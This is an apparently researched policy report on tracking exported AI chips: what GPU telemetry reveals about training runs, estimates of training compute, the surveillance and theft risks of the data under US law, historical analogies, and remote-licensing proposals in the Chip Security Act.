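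Of the studies on this question, Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses data closest to what a vendor's dashboard would show. The data comes from nine counters that Nvidia GPUs provide without slowing the job, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. The study's classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and it worked almost as well on GPU models missing from its training data. Accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised jobs, so the method is much less reliable when operators try hard to disguise their work.

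Nvidia lists all nine counters among the data Fleet Intelligence collects, but by default the agent exports readings only once a minute, according to Nvidia's manual page *Configuration*. The operator can change that interval to anything from one second to 24 hours. Rahman and Tajdari took a reading every second and classified windows of 5 to 30 seconds. At one reading a minute, most of those windows would be empty, so their accuracy figure doesn't carry over to the default setting. The figure would become relevant if Nvidia made one-second reporting a condition of supply.

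Some traces also reveal which model is running. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recorded only power and temperature while a data-centre GPU ran eight public language models. They needed only an ordinary user's access to the machine. Their software identified the right model family 89% of the time on average, and accuracy stayed at about 89% when another job shared the GPU. Within two of the families, it also identified the number of layers or attention heads (basic measures of a model's design) without error.

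These results are weaker evidence about frontier models. The software had already seen traces of every candidate, so it could recognise a known model but not describe a secret one. The largest language model tested had only three billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found that power stops rising once a chip nears its limit, after which a bigger model just takes longer. Still, Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers should disable telemetry for security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing. A neocloud that took this advice might no longer meet Nvidia's own monitoring requirement.

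Network records can show how a developer has organised a training run. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) identified every training job on a large platform, and how each job divided its work among machines, from one minute of network switch records. These records list the sender, receiver, size and timing of each transfer. Cloud providers can collect them, but Nvidia's list covers only how much data each GPU moves, not which machine is at the other end.

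Other researchers clamp a probe around a GPU's power cable to measure its current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, could tell training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work apart from five seconds of current readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector only to an operator's declared work, and it flagged nearly all the training as inconsistent with that work. Each study used a single H200 GPU, and an inspector would need physical access to each site to take the same measurements.

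| Study | Data | Readings | Result | Does Fleet Intelligence have this access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 training jobs | 7 GPU sensors, about 9 times a second | Model design: 93% | Same signals, but at most once a second |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 GPU models | 9 counters, once a second | Training or not: 98.2% | Yes, if the operator raises the default rate |
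| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 100 traces per model | Power and temperature, 7 times a second | Language-model family: 89% | Same signals, but at most once a second |
| Jiang and colleagues | Jobs on a production platform | One minute of switch records | Training jobs and division of work: 100% | No |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 traces from one GPU | Current, 10 million times a second | Training, inference or non-AI: 97% | No |
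| Kimpson | 23.4 hours from one GPU | Current, about 200,000 times a second | Undeclared training: at least 99.9% of five-second windows | No |

### Estimating the size of a training run

Suppose that an operator trains one model for 30 days (about 2.59 million seconds) on the 16,384 H100-class chips from the earlier example, at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. The run takes

16,384 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

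An observer who knew only the number of chips and the dates could calculate a ceiling of 4.2 × 10²⁵. The telemetry supplies the 40%. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, all of them at Nvidia, derive it from two readings, both of which Fleet Intelligence collects:

utilisation ≈ share of cycles with tensor cores active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed).

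Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in AI. If they are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is 40%. In controlled tests, a corrected version of this formula was accurate to within two percentage points. Across 608 real training jobs, its results matched the figures reported by the training software less closely, with a correlation of 0.78. Some of the software's figures were wrong. For one job, the software reported 54% utilisation when the hardware counters showed 26%.

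The reading usually labelled "GPU utilisation" would be a poor substitute. As *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains, it measures the share of time a chip is busy, including time spent mostly waiting for data. A reading of 95% would put the example run at 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the true figure. An observer would also need to know the number format, because an H100's peak speed is roughly twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Wrongly assuming 16-bit would roughly halve the estimate.

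The formula can be roughly checked against Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, for 54 days according to Jiang and colleagues. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth below the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta published. That is close enough to rank developers by the size of their runs.

Models of different sizes can take the same total number of operations to train. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations could produce a 375-billion-parameter model trained on 7.5 trillion tokens or a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 28 trillion. An observer would need other evidence to tell which one was trained.

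The end of the run is easier to see. Power and tensor-core activity would fall on all 16,384 chips at once, then either stay low or take on the irregular pattern of serving. An observer taking readings once a minute would see the drop almost immediately but would have to wait a while to rule out a crash. A competitor with this information could guess that a new model was on its way before the developer announced it.

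### Limits of the inference

An operator who reports once a minute hides the individual training steps but not the size of the run. In simulations of a whole data centre's power, Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second to detect the rhythm of training. Readings a minute apart would still give nearly the same estimate of total operations, because the tensor-core counter averages activity over the period between readings. Turning off the agent's profiling component, which Nvidia's manual uses as an example, should remove the tensor-core reading, but the power and ordinary utilisation readings would remain.

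Telemetry from a shared cluster is harder to interpret because 16,384 busy chips might be running one job or forty unrelated ones. Jiang and colleagues could separate the jobs because they knew which machines were communicating. Without those records, an observer could group chips that start and stop together, which would probably work for a large run but not for many small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that classification gets less accurate when a developer splits training among several cloud providers, because each provider sees only its own part. The loss of accuracy is smaller for a chip vendor that receives telemetry from many providers.

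False alarms could also harm honest operators. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabeled about 3% of the non-training samples in their tests as training. At that rate, a chip that served users all day would trigger about 88 false alarms in 2,880 half-minute samples. An investigator should look for a pattern that lasts for hours before accusing anyone. Kimpson and colleagues warn that their method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it.

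Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of job. A model for translating contracts and one for designing drugs could produce the same trace if they had the same architecture and ran on the same hardware. Telemetry doesn't identify the customer either, so it could not by itself show whether a neocloud was complying with the remote-access rule.

Other signals can reveal content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered model weights from physical emissions, and others that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model processed it. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tests whether encrypted traffic between users and a model reveals which model it is and the category of prompt. None of these signals are on Nvidia's list. The reassurance about content applies to the counters that Fleet Intelligence collects now,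 and a version that collected more would need a new assessment.

### Verification and trade secrets

Some governance researchers want this inference to work because a rule that applies only to large training runs is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when one is happening. The US executive order that required reports on large clusters also covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until the government rescinded it in January 2025. The cluster in the example would have reached that threshold after about 179 days.

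*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends that cloud providers develop ways to classify their customers' workloads, starting with the chip counts and hours they already record for billing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests taking the measurements from AI chips or network switches and using hardware to show that the reports are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because its counters give no access to weights, training data or the settings a developer chose.

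An operator's trade secrets include much more than the content of its computations. The size of a run, its end date, how efficiently the developer uses its chips and how many customers a finished model attracts are commercially valuable. Jiang and colleagues report that tenants usually refuse to share job configurations even with the platform that hosts them. A model's architecture can also be sensitive for security reasons. Chaudhuri and colleagues built substitutes for two image-recognition models from the details they had extracted. Images altered to fool the substitutes also fooled the originals about 93% of the time.

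A regulator would also need to be able to trust the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the hardware protects the counters from tampering and signs the reports. Nvidia's attestation does not cover the telemetry, which passes through software on a server that the operator controls. Until chips sign the telemetry too, operators could alter it to hide forbidden training, so compulsory reporting will expose honest operators' business more reliably than forbidden training.

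## Could the tracking data be turned to surveillance or stolen?

Both are possible, but nobody has documented any abuse of chip-location data, and the critics who warn of it cite no case of misuse by a government, an employee or an intruder. That is only mildly reassuring, because Nvidia did not release Fleet Intelligence for general use until May 2026, and a company that receives an intelligence order is usually forbidden to discuss it. For now, any estimate of the risk has to rest on who could access the data and what happened to comparable systems.

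### Reports and audits

Lawmakers intend tracking data to reach the government through reports to BIS. Huizenga's June draft of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce require a report when a check fails, but it would also let Commerce verify any exported chip's owner and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", whether or not a check had failed. The draft sets no retention period, no list of permitted uses and no duty to notify owners of a breach. It would require Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity, but only for the stronger mechanisms that might follow. For the initial mechanisms, it relies on consultation with experts and the public.

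Most of the draft's protection comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1761(h) shields export-control records from freedom-of-information requests, such as a competitor's request for a neocloud's chip count, unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. But the same section requires agencies to share information relevant to enforcement with one another, and it lets congressional committees request the records. It therefore protects owners from publicity much better than from new uses of the data inside government. The draft also adopts section 1762, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so an owner who thought Commerce was collecting too much would struggle to challenge it in court.

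Audits are less frequent than pings but reveal more each time. An inspector who comes to count GPUs also sees the building, its security and perhaps the tenants' names on the equipment. BIS usually needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a foreign site, but Nvidia's site visits need only the customer's agreement, and a customer that wants more chips is unlikely to refuse.

US export rules already require the parties to an export to keep records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. Fleet Intelligence could add a great deal to those records. NVIDIA presents the tool as an aid to BIS audits but hasn't said whether an auditor would see a short confirmation or the whole dashboard.

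### Orders to American companies

A foreign neocloud that keeps its operating records in its own building has some protection from US investigators, who would usually have to ask the neocloud's government for help. Fleet Intelligence sends a copy of the records to Nvidia, an American company, so investigators can seek them from Nvidia instead.

The CLOUD Act makes it easier for the US government to obtain tracking data stored abroad. Congress passed it in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires communication, storage and computing providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, including customer records and the content of messages, wherever they store it. If Nvidia stored a German neocloud's telemetry in Frankfurt but could retrieve it from California, the server's location would not protect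 the data.

Under the Act, investigators still need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant. To get an order for detailed customer records, they must show a court specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation. Foreign customers get little extra protection. The Act has a procedure for cancelling an order that conflicts with foreign law, but it covers only the content of communications, and only where the foreign country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain does. A list of GPUs and their temperatures is probably not content. Nvidia could still ask a court to weigh the conflict under older case law, but the outcome would be less certain.

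Whether the CLOUD Act covers services like Fleet Intelligence is unsettled. If it doesn't, customers gain little, because prosecutors can subpoena a company's ordinary business records and BIS has its own subpoena powers. If it does, customers gain one protection, because the Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, forbids covered providers to volunteer customer records to the government, except in cases such as an emergency or when the customer consents. Nvidia could obtain that consent through its terms.

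Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad for intelligence purposes by compelling communications providers to help. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), the agencies use it on hundreds of thousands of people each year. A special court approves the procedures annually but doesn't approve individual targets. Foreign companies can also be targets, even if they aren't suspected of a crime.

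In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider to include businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The new definition seems broad enough to cover a data-centre operator and perhaps a monitoring service. A neocloud's emails with Nvidia about its fleet certainly count as communications. It is much less clear whether a GPU's power readings do, and no public court ruling appears to settle the question.

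Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but McDaniel explains that collection continues until the court's current yearly authorisation ends, which should be no later than June 2027, and that companies must still hand over material until then. Some lawmakers feared that companies would use the lapse to challenge their orders, although people on both sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* describes disagreement about what a lapse means.

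The power may soon return. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to extend it through the annual defence bill, which is also the bill most likely to include the Chip Security Act. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, names Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner as the Democrats pushing for renewal. Both articles are hostile to the programme. If the plan succeeds, one law could both create new records about foreign data centres and restore a power that the government might use to obtain them.

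Nvidia could also share information without an order. Huang made a general promise to the Senate to do so, and Nvidia's November release announced a new vice president for global intelligence. The executive's team, whose members have held government positions, will "engage stakeholders in the Intelligence and National Security community". The team may only pass on tips about smuggling rings, but foreign customers cannot check, and Nvidia has not published rules on which Fleet Intelligence data the team may see.

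### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have already tracked some AI chips without a mandate. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that officials secretly placed location trackers in shipments they thought likely to end up in China. Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, and five others in the server supply chain said they knew of it. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. One 2024 shipment had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

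According to the sources, BIS is typically involved, sometimes with the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations. None of the agencies confirmed it. Dell said it was unaware of any such government initiative, and Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Nvidia's statement is consistent with the report, which doesn't accuse it of installing anything. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources, but there are several of them, and the method was used as early as 1985, when customs officers with a search warrant put a tracker in a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft.

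The libertarian magazine *Reason*, which opposes the controls, says in *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* that such tracking requires a warrant or the company's consent. It relies on *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS device on a suspect's car. The law is less strict than that. In *Jones*, the court held that attaching the device and following the car was a search, but did not decide when such a search needs a warrant. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), it allowed agents to hide a tracker in a container with the seller's consent before the buyer received it, but required a warrant to track it inside a private home. One of Reuters' sources said that agents sometimes rely on administrative approval alone. A foreign buyer outside the United States can expect little protection from the Fourth Amendment.

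These trackers covered selected shipments under investigation, and a tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the server. A mandate would cover every exported chip for years. But owners would know about a mandate, while an honest buyer whose supplier looked suspicious could have received a hidden tracker and never found out. Reuters could not determine how often the authorities used the trackers, so the public doesn't know how many innocent shipments they followed. Its report describes an investigative method, not misuse of the data.

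### Insiders and intruders

Some of the people who run a tracking system will be able to read its records, and a foreign government or a competitor could pay one of them for access. In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he was paid to pass on information about users. Federal employees who leak confidential business information commit a crime, and company employees can be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets, but these laws punish only leaks that someone detects. Preventing leaks depends on who can search the records and whether anyone reviews the searches, and Nvidia has not published those details for Fleet Intelligence.

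Hackers have broken into both organisations most likely to hold the data, BIS and Nvidia. In 2006, an attack through Chinese servers forced BIS to replace hundreds of computers and cut most of its staff off from the internet for weeks. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the emails of Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, who oversaw export controls. Nvidia confirmed in 2022 that an intruder had stolen employees' passwords and company information. None of these attacks involved chip-location data, and both organisations have presumably improved their defences since, but a safeguard that works only if nobody ever breaks in would still be a poor one for either.

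Encryption protects readings on their way to Nvidia, and the agent's public code lets outsiders look for flaws. Neither helps much if someone breaks into the portal where Nvidia keeps the readings from many customers. Deleting old records and storing the names of chip holders separately from the results of location checks would limit what an intruder could take.

### Is a map of the world's chips worth stealing?

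Critics of the Chip Security Act argue that tracking would create a target. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns of a global footprint that "does more to broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that, because American and allied customers buy the same chips, an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking software could learn where chips sit in government, military and critical infrastructure systems. It adds that the same flaw might let an attacker disable the chips.

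Both pieces respond to the original 2025 bill, and neither cites a theft of chip-location data. Hoefer is a Washington government-relations strategist. The Center is a policy group with close ties to Venable, a law firm with technology clients, and its article doesn't name its funders. These interests gave the authors reason to emphasise the drawbacks of regulation, though they don't make the argument wrong.

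Some of Hoefer's examples fit the current proposals poorly. He writes about beacons and GPS components, but the June draft does not direct Commerce to require any location check that needs new hardware. He also says that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that smugglers could easily get around it. This is compatible with his fear of a revealing map, because if smugglers evade the checks and honest owners don't, the map will be most accurate about honest owners.

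Satellite images, planning records and press releases already reveal the largest AI data centres, but a stolen registry would add smaller sites, the names of the holders and exact chip counts. Having all of this in one place would save a foreign intelligence service a lot of work. The June draft exempts chips inside the United States, so its registry would mostly expose foreign owners. American owners would still have reason to worry about flaws in the firmware if Nvidia installed the same version everywhere.

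The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would keep the location data unless they had a problem to report, with no live feed to the government. That would be a worthwhile safeguard, but the bill doesn't guarantee it. The bill allows a government registry and would also let the Commerce Secretary verify chips' locations, a power it has included since its introduction in May 2025, as Reason notes.

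The critics would still have a point if only companies held the data, because governments could demand it through subpoenas or intelligence orders, and thieves could target corporate servers instead of government ones. Splitting the data among many companies would reduce what a thief could get from a single break-in. But Nvidia dominates the market, and if it ran the checks for all its customers, it would hold most of the data.

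### Function creep and the Clipper chip

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified it. The Chip Security Act already leaves room for it. Under the June draft, Commerce would look for ways to detect whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, and the word "accessed" could cover customers who rent computing remotely. In a notice from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the chairman of the House China Select Committee praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power", a much broader aim than catching smugglers. Rehman would like to use the same records to verify a treaty. Each of these uses is defensible, so a purpose limit would have to be in the law from the start to have much effect.

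Opponents often compare the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency designed and the White House announced in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy, with half at each of two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent the call's encrypted key in a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Investigators with legal authority could combine the two halves of the chip's key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

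In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip's law enforcement access field. It let users keep the strong encryption while locking the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is therefore wrong to say that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". No one is known to have stolen the stored keys. Clipper failed because few people wanted it. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and the government had given up on it by 1996. The episode is therefore better evidence that determined evaders may defeat a mandated check than that the check will expose honest users.

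The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison, arguing that location checks need no new hardware and cannot read what a chip is computing, and that companies would run them openly. The second argument is the strongest, because a ping contains no communications to intercept. It is less reassuring for Fleet Intelligence, whose telemetry reveals quite a lot about a customer's business.

The hardware point partly works against the Fund. A software check is cheaper and easier to remove than a special chip, but it is also easier to expand, because an update could make it collect more data. As for openness, the Clipper programme was publicly known, although its encryption algorithm was classified. Clipper was also voluntary for private buyers, a choice that foreign owners of AI chips would not have under a mandate.

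### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999, Intel announced that its new Pentium III processors would carry a permanent serial number that software could read. Intel said the number would make online shopping more secure and help companies track their computers. Privacy groups feared that websites and advertisers would use it to recognise the same person everywhere, and called for a boycott. Intel quickly agreed to ship the chips with the number switched off by default. A German computer magazine then reported that software could switch it back on without the user's knowledge. In 2000 Intel dropped the feature from its next generation of processors.

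The resemblance to chip tracking is fairly close. Both involve a permanent identifier that its maker first promoted for managing equipment. But no large-scale tracking with Intel's number ever came to light, so the case shows that people feared tracking and protested successfully, not that the number was abused.

The main difference between the Intel case and chip tracking is that Intel's number could have been used to track individuals around the internet, whereas a GPU's identifier is used to track a company's equipment. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also already have permanent identifiers, which customers use for maintenance and security, so the dispute is about who receives them. Finally, Intel had millions of customers who could buy from its rival AMD, while a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next delivery is in a much weaker position to protest.

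### Wiretap systems in Athens and the United States

Phone networks provide the clearest examples of intruders turning a lawful monitoring function against a network's users. In 2003, a software upgrade from Ericsson added wiretapping functions to Vodafone Greece's exchanges. The functions were idle because Vodafone had not bought the separate program that its staff would have used to order and log wiretaps. Around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, intruders installed hidden software that used these functions to copy calls from about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The wiretaps continued until March 2005. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the break-in.

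This attack was so damaging because the exchanges carried conversations and could copy them, whereas a location check handles only a signed reply and its timing. The Athens intruders also had to alter the exchanges' software, but the agent on an Nvidia customer's server is read-only. Someone who broke into Nvidia's portal could still read customers' telemetry there. The more useful parallel is that the intruders exploited an idle function nobody was watching. If Nvidia put location checks into firmware worldwide, data centres that never used them would have the code too, and their staff might not think to monitor it.

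The other example is Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. In 2024, investigators found that it had broken into several American phone companies. According to the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The group seems to have entered largely through ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and probably not through the wiretap systems, so removing those systems would have prevented only part of the damage.

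Chip-tracking data is more like call records than recorded conversations. Call records show who contacted whom and when, and a chip registry shows who holds which chips and where. Exposing this data would usually cause commercial rather than personal harm, except where a site's location is secret. The stolen surveillance requests suggest a risk that neither side of the chip debate has discussed much. A smuggling network that obtained a record of failed location checks and open BIS inquiries would learn which of its buyers the authorities already suspected. BIS therefore has its own reason to keep such a file small and store it separately from the registry.

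## Does tracking give anyone the means to switch a chip off remotely?

Tracking by itself doesn't let anyone switch a chip off. In a location check, the chip has to sign a random number and return it quickly, and a chip that fails keeps working as before. Remote disablement, which means stopping or slowing a chip from a distance against its owner's wishes, needs something more, such as firmware that won't run without a current licence. But a tracking system already contains several of the parts a shutdown function would use, so a vendor that tracked its chips would have less left to build.

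*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats location verification and offline licensing, under which a chip needs a renewable permit to run, as separate mechanisms. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, also calls the two "independent" in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI. In his version of the location check, a trusted device inside the data centre can place each GPU to within a mile. Foster wants licences as well because a location check "doesn't actually stop you from stealing the chips".

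### What the two functions share

Tracking and remote switch-off both rely on device keys. A key unique to each chip lets a vendor issue a licence to one chip and refuse it to another, instead of having to treat every chip of a given model the same way.

Tracking and remote shut-off also both rely on signed firmware. A GPU with secure boot checks the maker's signature on its firmware at start-up and won't load anything else. This protects honest owners against tampered firmware, and attestation would be of little use without it. It also prevents owners from removing a function the maker has added. If Nvidia can deliver location checks in a firmware update, as AI Frontiers reported, it could probably deliver a licence check the same way.

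The last shared part is a channel to the vendor. Fleet Intelligence already provides one, but its agent is read-only and doesn't carry commands to the GPU. A future version could carry licence renewals, but the GPU would also need firmware that acted on them.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a remote shutdown function in the firmware of an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Much of that firmware is proprietary, so customers can't entirely rule one out, but this isn't evidence that the function exists.

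### Four ways to stop a chip

| Route | What must exist beforehand | Does it work without a connection? | Is it in current products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | A licence check in the chip, a clock or usage counter that the owner can't reset, and a block on older firmware | Yes, the chip stops when the licence runs out | Not as a condition of running a data-centre GPU, but some Nvidia software has one |
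| Firmware update | Signed firmware and a way to install it | Only if somebody installs it on site | The update route exists, but no disabling update is publicly known |
| Revoked certificate | A device certificate, a revocation service and other systems that reject chips without valid certificates | Not directly, and the chip itself keeps computing | Yes, for customers that require attestation |
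| Withdrawn software and support | Nothing in the chip, only the owner's dependence on the vendor | Installed software usually keeps working | Yes, any vendor can do this |

An expiring licence is the only way to stop an unconnected chip without anyone visiting it, because the chip stops by default unless somebody renews the licence. Nvidia already uses a somewhat similar system in its virtual-GPU software, which lets several users share one GPU. The software borrows time-limited licences from a server and reduces performance if it can't get one. An owner who doesn't use this software can still run the GPU.

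Data-centre operators normally install GPU firmware themselves, so Nvidia would have to persuade or deceive them into installing a harmful update, or gain the ability to install it directly, which it hasn't announced. An operator could refuse the update, but would also miss any security fixes in the same package.

Nvidia has shown that firmware can slow one kind of work without slowing others. In 2021 it sold gaming cards that detected Ethereum mining, a way of earning cryptocurrency, and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia announced the limit before the cards went on sale, so this was not remote disablement. A few weeks later it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on one model, which suggests that such controls can fail by mistake.

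Revoking a chip's certificate can lead other systems to refuse to work with it. For example, a bank that rents GPUs might release its decryption keys only to a GPU that passes attestation. If Nvidia revoked the GPU's certificate, the bank's software would not send it data, though the GPU could still work for customers who didn't require attestation. A neocloud could lose much of its business this way if many of its customers required attestation.

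Withdrawing software and support is even slower, and it requires no tracking. The installed drivers would keep working, but the owner would miss security fixes and support for new AI software, and would struggle to replace failed parts. The effect might take months or years.

A geofence, which the Chip Security Act mentions alongside kill switches, would combine location verification with one of these ways of disabling a chip. For example, a licensing server could renew a chip's licence only after the chip had passed a location check. This is the most direct way a tracking system could be used to disable chips. Unless the system allowed for repairs, a poor internet connection could then leave an honest owner unable to use the chip.

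### Offline licensing and its successors

Two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), developed the licensing idea in January 2024. RAND's report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms proposed a licence that permits a limited amount of processing, after which the user would need a new one, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. RAND also described a "fixed set" mechanism, which makes it harder to assemble a large cluster by limiting which other chips a chip can communicate with. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggested using firmware updates to put an operating licence on exported chips and tying that licence to the export licence.

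The blog struct (2024) compares both proposals to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films they have bought. The comparison is apt in one respect, since the buyer owns the device but somebody else decides what it may do. The blog also points out that both kinds of control depend on remote attestation and tamper detection, which chipmakers otherwise sell as protection for the customer.

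In April 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* proposed a version that would need no new hardware. The chip would check that its firmware was genuine, block a return to older versions and store licence information in protected memory. Many chips have these features, and the paper estimates that such chips could support offline licensing within a year. The design existed only on paper, and no vendor has announced a product based on it.

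In Foster's version, the licence would last for a set time instead of a set amount of processing. He suggests renewing it every six months. Each time the GPU started, it would check a trusted clock, and it wouldn't boot if the licence had expired. The clock could be inside the GPU module, so the machine wouldn't need a permanent connection, but its owner would have to accept a secure boot process that nobody could bypass.

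*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for ARIA, a British government research agency, describes a later, more ambitious system that could enforce many different rules. A "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip, and a secure enclosure protects both against tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions that a maker would build into new chips and others that it could retrofit.

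*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the guarantee processor as a small supervisor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. Besides checking licences, it could count operations, cap the size of a dataset or verify a model's architecture. It could also prove, without revealing the underlying data, that the owner had followed a rule. An owner might therefore disclose less than under Fleet Intelligence but give up more control, because the supervisor could stop a forbidden job and its rules could change after the sale.

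These supervisors are still only concepts, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends work on simpler offline licences in the meantime. Another design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which would check for permission before allowing essential operations. This would remove the single point of attack found in a firmware design, but it would work only in future chips. A change in the law could not add the necessary hardware to chips that lack it. One estimate is that enforcement built into hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to reach enough chips.

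### How fast a fleet would stop

Suppose that the neocloud from the earlier examples has 16,384 GPUs, each with a 90-day licence, and that the renewal dates are evenly spread. One morning the licensing body refuses all further renewals. If the chips check their licences continuously, the share that has stopped after *t* days is

*t* ÷ 90, for *t* up to 90.

About 182 GPUs stop each day. Half the fleet, or 8,192 GPUs, stops within 45 days, and the rest by day 90. With Foster's six-month licences, half the fleet would take about three months to stop. His design checks the licence only at start-up, so a GPU would keep running until its first restart after the licence expires.

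The operator could lose useful capacity much faster than it lost GPUs. The fleet consists of servers with eight GPUs each, and many large jobs need all eight. If the renewal dates are scattered at random within servers, the chance that a server still has all its GPUs after a week is about

(83 ÷ 90)⁸ ≈ 52%.

Nearly half the servers would therefore have lost at least one GPU, although fewer than 8% of the GPUs had stopped. A sensible operator would give all the GPUs in a server the same renewal date. If it gave the whole fleet one date, all the GPUs would work until that day and then stop together.

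Early renewal would give the operator more time. If each GPU renewed its licence 30 days before expiry, every GPU would have between 30 and 90 days left when the refusal came, and half would stop by day 60. The operator could use the first month, before any GPU stopped, to appeal or find other hardware. The licensing body might dislike the delay because a smuggler would get the extra month too.

### The study clause

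Foster originally wanted a law that covered both tracking and disabling chips. In early May 2025 he said his bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from booting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Blocking unlicensed chips would be more complex to implement than tracking, but Foster thought it was time to start discussing both.

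The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Tom Cotton introduced, would require location verification and give the Commerce and Defense departments a year to assess further mechanisms. The assessment would have to cover "methods to modify the functionality" of "illicitly acquired" chips, which could mean slowing a chip as well as stopping it. Although the clause is aimed at smuggled chips, nobody knows at the time of export which chips smugglers will take, so any mechanism would have to be in honest owners' chips too.

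Foster described this part of the bill as "a study but not a mandate" and said the mechanism he had in mind was time-limited licensing. The bill would at first require only a study, but that study could lead to a mandate without another vote in Congress. If the Commerce Secretary found a mechanism appropriate, the Secretary "shall" require it on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. The bill allows one year for the study, so a disabling function could become compulsory within three years of enactment.

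The Secretary could also require a mechanism for any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate, not only to stop smuggling. There are some checks on this power. The study would have to analyse costs, lost performance and new vulnerabilities, and Congress would receive a report before any requirement took effect. The requirement would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would not cover an installed chip that stayed with its owner.

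A marked-up draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, appears to narrow the clause by deleting the item on modifying chips. It also adds that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch. But the draft keeps the word "shall" for any enhancement the Secretary finds appropriate.

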